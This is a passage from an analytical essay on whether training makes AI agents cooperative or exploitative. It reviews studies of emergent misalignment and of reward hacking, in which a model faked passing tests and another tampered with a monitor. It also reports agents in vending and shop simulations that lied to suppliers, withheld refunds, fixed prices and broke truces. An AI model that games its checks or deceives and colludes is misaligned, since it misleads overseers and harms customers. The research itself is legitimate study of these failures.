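Narrow training can have much stranger effects than this. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call broad bad behaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

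Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the intent its training examples imply as well as their content.

If so, payoff training in a game may be fairly mild. Defection is a permitted move in a prisoner's dilemma, and telling a model to score points is close to telling it to defect. A model could learn to defect without learning to be an assistant that harms people. Rewarding an agent for deceiving customers is closer to the insecure-code case, because the customers haven't agreed to play a game.

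Emergent misalignment does not require assistant training. A base model fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned, and at a higher rate than its post-trained version. Betley and colleagues advise caution about the size of this difference because they had to embed the questions in a web-programming task to get usable answers from the base model. Hostile answers can be hard to distinguish from insecure code in that format. They also cite work in which models without safety training became more misaligned than safety-trained ones. Both comparisons suggest that assistant training gives some protection against the spread of bad behaviour, although neither involved social dilemmas.

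### Training for beneficial traits

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that good behaviour can spread too. The researchers work for the models' developer, OpenAI, and many of their evaluations are internal to the company.

A language model wrote realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, in twelve domains. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard run of reinforcement learning, with rewards for replies that showed the intended trait. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data only. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests,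 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

Training in one domain also improved behaviour in another. When the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

One control bears on whether learning to be helpful makes a model generally nicer. The researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. None of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, whereas seven did under the trait reward. So rewarding helpfulness more did not make the model more honest or cautious, though it had presumably had plenty of helpfulness training already.

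Some of the improvement came from caution, since the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Refusals don't explain all of it, because when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only requests that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which look less like tests, but the average gain there was only 3.6 points. Perhaps some of the overall gain depends on recognizing a test, or perhaps these evaluations left less room to improve.

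### Reward hacking that stayed close to its training

A model hacks its reward when it earns the reward without doing the task, for example by overwriting the tests that check its code. Researchers trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, on varied coding tasks where they could hack the reward. They never told the models how, so the models had to find the tricks through reinforcement learning alone. GPT-OSS even replaced the command shell that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

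Both models then cheated more often in unfamiliar settings, including a chess environment, but mostly where the task resembled their training or the scoring was easy to guess. When finding a way to cheat in a new environment required some exploration, they often didn't explore.

The researchers found no broader change in the models' character. On six tests of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, both models scored close to zero before and after training, except that Kimi did some tampering with a monitor, as it had from the start. To try to provoke emergent misalignment, the researchers added an instruction partway through training that reward hacking was evil and forbidden, so that every further hack was an act of disobedience. The models soon went back to cheating, and their scores on the misbehaviour tests hardly changed.

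The researchers think the models most likely learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to seek reward. They could not rule out that their training was too weak, or too focused on software, to produce anything broader.

### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they first appear to. In both cases, the behaviour spread to situations that resembled the training. Jiao and colleagues found that selfish play carried over to other choices about points, and the reward hackers also cheated on other tasks with a score. The results differ on character, since the model trained on the prisoner's dilemma also described itself as more selfish or competitive, while the reward hackers showed essentially nothing undesirable on personality tests.

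The training method might account for this. Kimi and GPT-OSS did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples instead. Examples can teach a model behaviour that it would rarely produce, and so rarely be rewarded for, during reinforcement learning. But Jiao and colleagues and the OpenAI team both found broad effects from reinforcement learning, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

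Prior knowledge is another candidate. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models first learned about reward hacks from documents and then learned to use them through reinforcement learning. At about the time the cheating began, the models also started to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work. Documents that describe reward hacking as misconduct might teach a model to connect it with other misconduct. But broad misalignment also appeared when the models learned about the hacks from a prompt, so training on documents isn't essential.

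The simplicity of the winning strategy may also matter. Against a partner that always cooperates, a model can earn the maximum by defecting every time, and nothing in the training discourages it from applying that rule everywhere. The reward hackers needed different tricks for different tasks and had to pay attention to the details of each. This explanation is speculative, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found broad misalignment in environments that were probably at least as varied.

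*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) adds another factor, the capacity of the training method. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. A setting called the rank determines how many. Qwen2.5 models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned at low ranks. At higher ranks they learned the coding task better and showed less broad misalignment. The paper proposes that a model with little room to learn the narrow skill takes a shortcut and adopts a harmful character it learned in pretraining.

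Training all the parameters on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o but not Qwen2.5-32B, so developers can't assume that a training method and dataset that are safe for one model will be safe for another. A company that wants to know whether payoff training has changed its agent's behaviour on other tasks will have to test that agent. Changes are most likely in tasks that resemble the trained one.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

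In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) varied the order of training to test whether safety training survives later training. The agents worked on 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a drug but doesn't give the new dose. A safe agent asks for it, while an unsafe one guesses and updates the record.

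The experiment used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their developers had already given them safety training, but all four did poorly on safety, typically because they acted at the first opportunity. Plaut had planned to test whether helpfulness training would erode that training, but the models showed little safe behaviour to erode in these tasks, so he added safety training of his own.

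Each model went through five versions of DPO: for safety only, for helpfulness only, for safety and then helpfulness, for the reverse order, and for both at once. Half of the tasks served for training and the other half for testing, and other language models scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3. Plaut measured survival as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

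Suppose a model scores 2.5 after safety training, 1.5 after helpfulness training, and 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The final score is 0.84 above the helpfulness-only score, and the safety-only score is 1 above it, so 84% of the safety gain has survived. The same calculation with the roles exchanged shows how much helpfulness survives later safety training. The table gives both percentages for two strengths of DPO's penalty β.

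| Model | Safety kept, β = 0.05 | Safety kept, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness kept, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 89 | −10 | −21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79 | 64 | 24 | 27 |
| Phi 4 | 76 | 78 | 40 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 | 105 | −12 | 1 |
| Average | 84 | 84 | 11 | 4 |

Safety training largely survived, but helpfulness training did not. That rules out a general tendency for early training to persist. Plaut points out that it also counts against the penalty as the explanation, because both stages had the same kind of penalty, yet the safety stage moved the models much further.

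The way Plaut selected training pairs may explain much of the asymmetry. He used only pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Under his scoring, an agent that asks the user to choose between clear options typically gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while one that completes the task unsafely gets 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. Safety training could therefore use such pairs to teach the model to ask first. Their helpfulness scores differ by only 1 point, so the helpfulness data would normally have excluded them. Helpfulness training could discourage an outright refusal, which scores 0, but few of its pairs would have discouraged asking. Plaut allows that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, though he doubts it.

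In a social dilemma, payoff training directly rewards the behaviour that earlier training may have discouraged, which the helpfulness training mostly didn't do. The 84% is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to what would survive payoff training. Plaut also reviews less encouraging results from chat settings, where a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and even harmless data can weaken it.

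Plaut also found that, across all the training versions, the more a model gained in safety, the more it lost in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once followed the same trend. The trade-off was not built into the scores, which were almost uncorrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01), and agents such as GPT-5.1 did well on both. Plaut tried only DPO on one benchmark, so another method might make models both safer and more helpful.

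For agents trained to get results, the trade-off between caution and usefulness matters as much as the 84%. If an agent stays cautious mainly by being less useful, a company has a commercial reason to keep training it until the caution is gone.

### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

OpenAI's researchers tested whether trait training survives under more hostile conditions. They first prompted their models to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not just become less responsive to prompts in general.

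They then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far the scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice nearly as well as the other model did, at least on HealthBench. The main difference was that its bad behaviour spread less to other subjects. If payoff training works the same way, good earlier training won't stop an agent from learning to exploit its opponents, but it may limit how much the agent changes elsewhere.

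This resistance may not come from the beneficial traits. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Their test with harmful prompts avoids this problem because it used the baseline with equal training.

### Evidence from interacting agents

Most of these experiments bear on cooperation only by analogy. The models in the studies by Betley and colleagues and by OpenAI mainly answered users, the reward-hacking models wrote code, and Plaut's agents carried out tasks for a simulated user. None of the training pitted a model against another agent with its own payoff. The results help explain how training spreads or persists in general, but a model that stays honest with users may still exploit a competitor whenever it can.

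Jiao and colleagues trained their model against another player but tested it without one who could respond. An agent that gives nothing in a dictator game might still cooperate with a partner who reciprocates.

Two experiments, both on cooperative behaviour, included interaction in training as well as testing. Tennant and colleagues found that some of the moral strategies their agents had learned in the prisoner's dilemma carried over to other simple games. In the other experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B only on play in the Red-Black Game, a team exercise with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. The model then succeeded in 91.5% of trades in Sugarscape, a simulated economy it had not trained in, compared with 21.6% without the fine-tuning. Successful trading takes skill as well as goodwill, so some of this increase may just reflect better negotiation.

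There is less evidence from interacting agents on whether assistant training survives, and it is less reassuring. The moral rewards of Tennant and colleagues could overwrite a selfish strategy, so habits in such games seem to change when the reward changes. Companies are more likely to train in the other direction, from assistant to profit-seeker. Piche and colleagues did this, and the chat models' early cooperation did not last in the games.

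## Agents that run businesses and bargain for people

An agent that runs a shop handles money for weeks and deals with customers who can argue back. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, have had language-model agents run real and simulated businesses. In the first real shop, a Claude model was so generous that it lost money, and Anthropic suggested assistant training as a cause. In simulations the following year, newer Claude models lied to suppliers and fixed prices, although they had also been trained as assistants.

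### A shop that gave things away

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices, ordered stock by email and talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, on Slack, the company's chat system. Its prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

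Claudius, the agent running the shop, lost money. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and others used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount in a shop whose customers were almost all staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

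Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. This fits well with the discounts, which customers had pressed for. The prompt also made Claudius the owner of the business, so it wasn't giving away an employer's money. But it still refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

Helpfulness doesn't explain some of Claudius's other mistakes, which look like failures of planning and memory. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Selling it would have pleased the customer and made a large profit, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a while, it told customers to send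 payments to an account it had made up.

The metal cubes, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value, are harder to classify. Claudius quoted prices to enthusiastic customers without finding out what the cubes would cost. It may have been eager to say yes, but an agent that doesn't know its costs also can't tell that it is selling at a loss, even though comparing a price with a cost is easy once both are known.

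### Better tools and a lenient manager

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), changed many things at once. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It got customer records, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Its new instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Weeks with a loss became rare. Even some of the tungsten cubes sold at a profit, which became easier after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them.

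These models had been through assistant training and nobody had trained them specifically to run a shop, so assistant training didn't make losses inevitable. The design can't show how much each change contributed. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the discounts whichever model ran the shop.

One of the changes gives better evidence for the helpfulness explanation. The researchers added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Some of the generosity may therefore have shifted from discounts to refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it. The agents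 could see their costs by this time, so ignorance of them is a less likely explanation. However, some of the refunds may have been deserved.

Cash, the manager, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, as Anthropic points out, shared many of its blind spots. This made Cash a weak check on Claudius's excessive generosity.

Other failures in the second phase had little to do with generosity. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An employee also convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. The first two mistakes suggest ignorance of the law,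 and the third suggests gullibility.

Anthropic still suspected that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them decide like a friend who wants to be nice. That explanation fits the refunds much better than the onions or the wage offer. A cleaner test would give the agent full information about its costs, then compare losses from pleasing customers who ask for something with losses of the same size that please nobody. If better tools eliminated only the losses that please nobody, helpfulness would be the more likely cause of the others.

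### Agents on both sides of a sale

Claudius's customers often tried to take advantage of it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models represented both the buyer and the seller. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about which belongings they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

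The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The researchers also ran three other versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of the four versions, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

Participants completed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them. The researchers compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two versions. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences matter because the median price was only $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

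The same company had given both models assistant training, so Haiku's worse deals probably reflect less skill rather than more kindness. Opus got its better prices at the other party's expense, but its additional deals may have left both sides better off.

The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, their average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

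Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Perhaps assistant training kept the agents agreeable whatever people requested, as Yadav and colleagues suggested about their greedy bargainers. The evidence for this is weak, because participants chose their own instructions and 69 people is a small sample for detecting a difference of a dollar or two. The agents could follow odd instructions, as when one negotiated as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck at its owner's request.

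### Vending-Bench across 2026

Project Deal's market was not very competitive. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation in which an agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. Some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries can fail, and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The prompt, which Radio Royal quotes, tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its balance.

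In a version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, they can email, trade with and send money to one another, and a solo run of the benchmark takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The table follows the Claude models through 2026. The balances are averages from solo runs, usually five or six per model. The counts of runs with cartels come from separate business simulations at Andon Labs.

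| Model | Solo balance | Price-fixing | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Organized a cartel in the Arena | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers and rivals |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Formed cartels | Similar deception |
| Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs | No deception found |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs | Lied to a supplier, tried to control a rival's supplies |
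| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed and joined agreements | Invented quotes, broke 11 truces, paid almost no refunds |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None | Gave suppliers false price histories |

Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro made $5,478 and GPT-5.2 made $3,591. Some of Opus 4.6's methods were dishonest. Inc. reports that it offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. According to Claude World, it got a 40% price cut from a supplier after falsely claiming that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. At the end of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

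In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied it. These episodes show that the model could behave this way under this prompt, but not how often it did.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) found none of this deception. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

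Some of the earlier behaviour returned with Fable 5 in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

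Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This is only weak evidence of a difference, because a gap at least this big would occur about one time in ten if both models had the same underlying rate. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and coordination was more than twice as common per email, so it was both more active and more inclined to collude.

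Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in six Arena runs in July. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, by Andon Labs' count, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also made up competing quotes to bargain with suppliers. It once recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between sellers.

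The pattern changed again in September. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. There were only four Arena games, and a model may stay out of cartels only because no other model invites it to join one. In the five runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 accepted proposals to collude but never made any, so it might not have colluded if its competitors had proposed nothing.

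### Whether misconduct paid

Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, but most of the failures that Andon Labs describes have nothing to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept its Coke prices well above its competitors' after sales had stopped. Honesty could explain some of the drop in earnings, since a false claim had won Opus 4.6 a 40% price cut, and Opus 4.8 accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

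Changing the reasoning setting also had a large effect on earnings, without changing the model's parameters. Opus 4.8 earned much more at the High setting than at Max, though still less than Opus 4.7. At Max it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, the units of text a model processes. This filled its working memory faster, so it had to condense its record of events more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost useful information this way.

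Fable 5's results also weaken the case for a link between misconduct and profit. It deceived suppliers and organized cartels, yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 when operating alone and finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. GPT-5.5 may have benefited from the cartels it refused to join, because a seller outside a cartel can undercut its members.

Opus 5 saved little by withholding refunds. Over six Arena runs, it refunded customers a total of $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. That was about $109 per run, or 1.5% of Sol's final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens with no clear penalty. This is correct as far as the score goes, but the saving was much too small to determine the winner.

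All of these models also earned far less than they could have. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the solo benchmark, roughly four times the $15,515 average of GPT-6 Astra, the best model in September. Better stock management, pricing and negotiation could presumably raise earnings far more than not paying refunds.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

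One agreement in the July games had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. As Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report, each agent was paying $1.50 for a bottled drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell it for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose three sellers share 300 customers, each of whom buys one bottle from the cheapest seller. This is close to the Arena, where customers almost always choose the cheapest option. If all three keep to an agreed price of $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. A seller that drops to $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192, while the others make nothing. If competition pushes every price down to $1.51, each seller makes $1. For the sellers, keeping the agreement is cooperation and undercutting it is defection.

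Customers are better off when the sellers don't cooperate. They pay $645 in total under the agreement and $453 at $1.51. The $192 difference equals the three sellers' combined gain from cooperating. In a real market, some customers would also stop buying at the higher price, which would be a further loss.

An experiment that measured only the sellers' choices would therefore give a stable cartel a perfect cooperation rate. It would also count Sol's price cut as a failure to cooperate, although the cut made the drink slightly cheaper. Sol was still dishonest, because its false promise persuaded the others to keep their prices up while it planned to undercut them. Broken truces are therefore hard to interpret. Opus 5 broke 11, which is evidence that its promises were unreliable, but if those were price agreements, customers were better off than if it had kept them.

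Assistant training could conceivably make collusion more likely. An obliging model may accept a friendly proposal from another seller, and the customers who will pay for it are not part of the conversation. This would fit Opus 4.8's habit of accepting proposals without making any, and the high prices that GPT-4o set in Lu and colleagues' simulated market. But Opus 4.8 also enforced its agreements by threatening competitors with a price war, which does not fit an obliging model, and GPT-5.5, also an assistant, turned down every proposal.

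### What could explain the change

All the models in these simulations had received assistant training, and most of them still fixed prices or deceived someone, so assistant training does not guarantee fair dealing. The evidence is weaker that newer training has turned generous shopkeepers into ruthless ones, because Claudius and Opus 4.6 were different models with different prompts, and Claudius served real colleagues while Opus 4.6 served simulated customers.

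Some evidence points to a change in the models themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also ran the office shop for part of the second phase, had declined to collude in earlier tests by Andon Labs, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Andon Labs observed that models older than Opus 4.6 often gave ethical reasons for behaving well, while Opus 4.8 seemed to decline mainly because it feared consequences. This evidence comes from selected passages of the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their choices. A more capable model may also simply notice more opportunities to cheat.

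The prompt is another possible cause. A helpful assistant told to do whatever it takes may cheat because it is following instructions, just as the agents in *CoopEval* defected after Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximize their points. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same overall goal behaved quite differently. Repeating the runs with a rule against deception and price-fixing would help show how much the prompt matters. In a separate test of AI managers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, an explicit instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, according to TechRepublic.

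Agents that suspect they are in a simulation can behave worse or better because of it. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 sometimes wondered what penalties the simulation might contain, and so behaved better. An agent that believes its customers are imaginary may lie to them and still be honest with real ones. But Fable 5 also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered proposing it in the same run under the name of market stabilization. It refused throughout to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided the acts that were easiest to detect rather than the most harmful ones.

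Andon Labs also argues that models misbehave when their training environment has rewarded misbehaviour. The controlled experiments showed that payoff training can produce greed and deception, but Anthropic has not published enough about how it trained these versions for outsiders to test whether that explains their behaviour. The versions may also differ in many other ways. For example, Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 against the specific behaviour that Andon Labs reported in earlier models. If so, the improvement might not extend to other kinds of misconduct.

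Low deception in one set of tests may also not carry over to another. TechFeed notes that days before the reports about the July games, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. That finding can be consistent with the results of the games, since the Arena rewards profit and its channel for reporting misconduct only sent an automatic reply.

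Real businesses could show whether the simulations predict how agents treat actual customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines, which had used six models and served more than 500 people. In 2026 the company gave Luna, a Claude-based agent, $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). For a fair comparison, the same model would have to run a real and a simulated shop with the same prompt and tools, and researchers would have to count the refunds owed and paid in both.

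## What present results can say about future agents

Nobody can yet test the trading and purchasing agents that companies will use in a few years. To predict from today's experiments that they will cooperate, one has to accept four claims:

1. Today's agents cooperate in some test.
2. A particular feature of these agents makes them cooperate.
3. Future agents will have the same feature.
4. Their situations will resemble the test closely enough for the feature to have the same effect.

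The first claim holds for only some models, since most of the recent ones defected in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. Whether the rest of the argument still holds when training changes depends on the feature named in the second claim. If models learned to cooperate from human text, they might keep cooperating after a change in post-training. If they learned it from preference optimization, the third claim fails once developers drop that stage or follow it with enough training that rewards defection.

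Obedience is a more awkward case. Future agents will almost certainly follow instructions, as today's do. But an agent that divides money equally when the prompt sets no goal may take all it can when its owner asks for profit. The fourth claim would then fail, because the same obedience would lead to the opposite behaviour.

The fourth claim is doubtful even for people. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) found that people's choices in experimental games do little to explain their behaviour outside the laboratory. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) cite this finding in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, and therefore treat their own results on language models as a reason for further research, not as conclusive evidence about models in actual use.

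If each of the last three claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. This weakens the argument that future agents will cooperate, but it isn't evidence that they will defect. Future agents could lack the feature that makes today's agents cooperate and still cooperate for another reason, such as a contract that makes cooperation profitable.

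### Three forecasts about training

Today's results should transfer best to future agents if developers keep a substantial amount of assistant training. The whole pattern of behaviour should then carry over, not just the generous part. Such agents would likely share often when the prompt sets no goal, mostly do what their owners ask, and differ from one company to the next. Some would probably also fix prices or lie to suppliers, as assistant-trained models did in the vending-machine simulations.

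Suppose instead that training consists mostly of outcome-based reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and office work. These tasks usually contain no rival, so their rewards don't directly favour defection. Training stages of this kind changed cooperation little in the Nemotron-Cascade checkpoints. The agents would probably become better at working out which move serves the goal in their prompt. An agent told to maximize its own payoff would then defect more reliably in a one-shot dilemma and cooperate more reliably under an enforceable contract. An agent's behaviour without a stated goal is harder to predict.

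Today's results are least useful if companies train agents directly against competitors. In that case, the experiments with payoff training are a better guide. They suggest that an agent learns to exploit partners that give in and to cooperate with partners that retaliate, so predicting its behaviour would require knowing which partners it trained with.

Published accounts of current training mostly describe a mixture of assistant training and outcome-based training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model for agents, describes SFT followed by one stage of reinforcement learning that covers terminal use, office work, mathematics, chat, safety and more. NVIDIA then trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, and combined their skills in a single student model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that subject scores each token by

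log p(teacher) − log p(student),

where p is the probability each model gave to that token. The student thus learns to write what the teacher would have written.

NVIDIA trained the chat teacher with several rounds of RLHF. Another teacher learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. Its training examples came from one model rewriting the hidden instruction until a second model followed it. This is the closest the described training comes to a contest between agents, and no teacher was rewarded for outbargaining a rival.

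The supervised fine-tuning data contained about 135,000 safety examples, compared with 3.7 million mathematics examples, not counting proofs. But such counts are a poor measure of influence. In OpenAI's experiment with beneficial traits, 5% of the reinforcement-learning data improved behaviour on many unrelated tests.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also combined more than ten specialists, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that a program can't easily check, it replaced the usual RLHF scoring model with written rubrics, and the model in training judges its own outputs against them. This requires only a small set of human annotations. Human preferences can still shape the model, but mainly through the rubrics the developers write.

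Some developers skip preference optimization. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes post-training that ends with reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers, which Mellum2's developers chose over RLHF. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, skipping preference optimization is common in work on reasoning and agents, which often starts from an instruction-tuned model. The resulting models may still have had assistant training, because the original developer may have included it in the instruction-tuned model.

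None of these accounts describes payoff training against rivals. This is only weak evidence that such training is rare, because a firm that adapts a model for bargaining has little reason to publish its method. Such training would also be easy to add to a system of specialist teachers, because a company could add a teacher that bargains for profit and leave the chat teacher unchanged. The combined agent might then be considerate in conversation and ruthless in negotiations, and testing it as an assistant would not reveal the ruthlessness.

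### When users copy what pays

Agents' behaviour can also change without new training, because users choose which model to run and what to tell it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who copy other users whose agents earn more.

The researchers prompted three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies with one of two attitudes. "Collective" prompts asked for a strategy that was, for example, altruistic or prosocial, and "Selfish" prompts asked for one that was, for example, self-interested or opportunistic. The model described each strategy in words and then turned it into a computer program. The programs played the games, so the researchers could simulate hundreds of agents without querying a model in every round.

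The games lasted 20 rounds. In the public goods game, the pot doubled. In the collective-risk game, everyone received 2 points each round if at least half the group cooperated, and each defector kept 1 more. In the common-pool game, a shared stock regrew if everyone showed restraint but could disappear permanently if everyone took a lot. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not punish a particular player or build a reputation.

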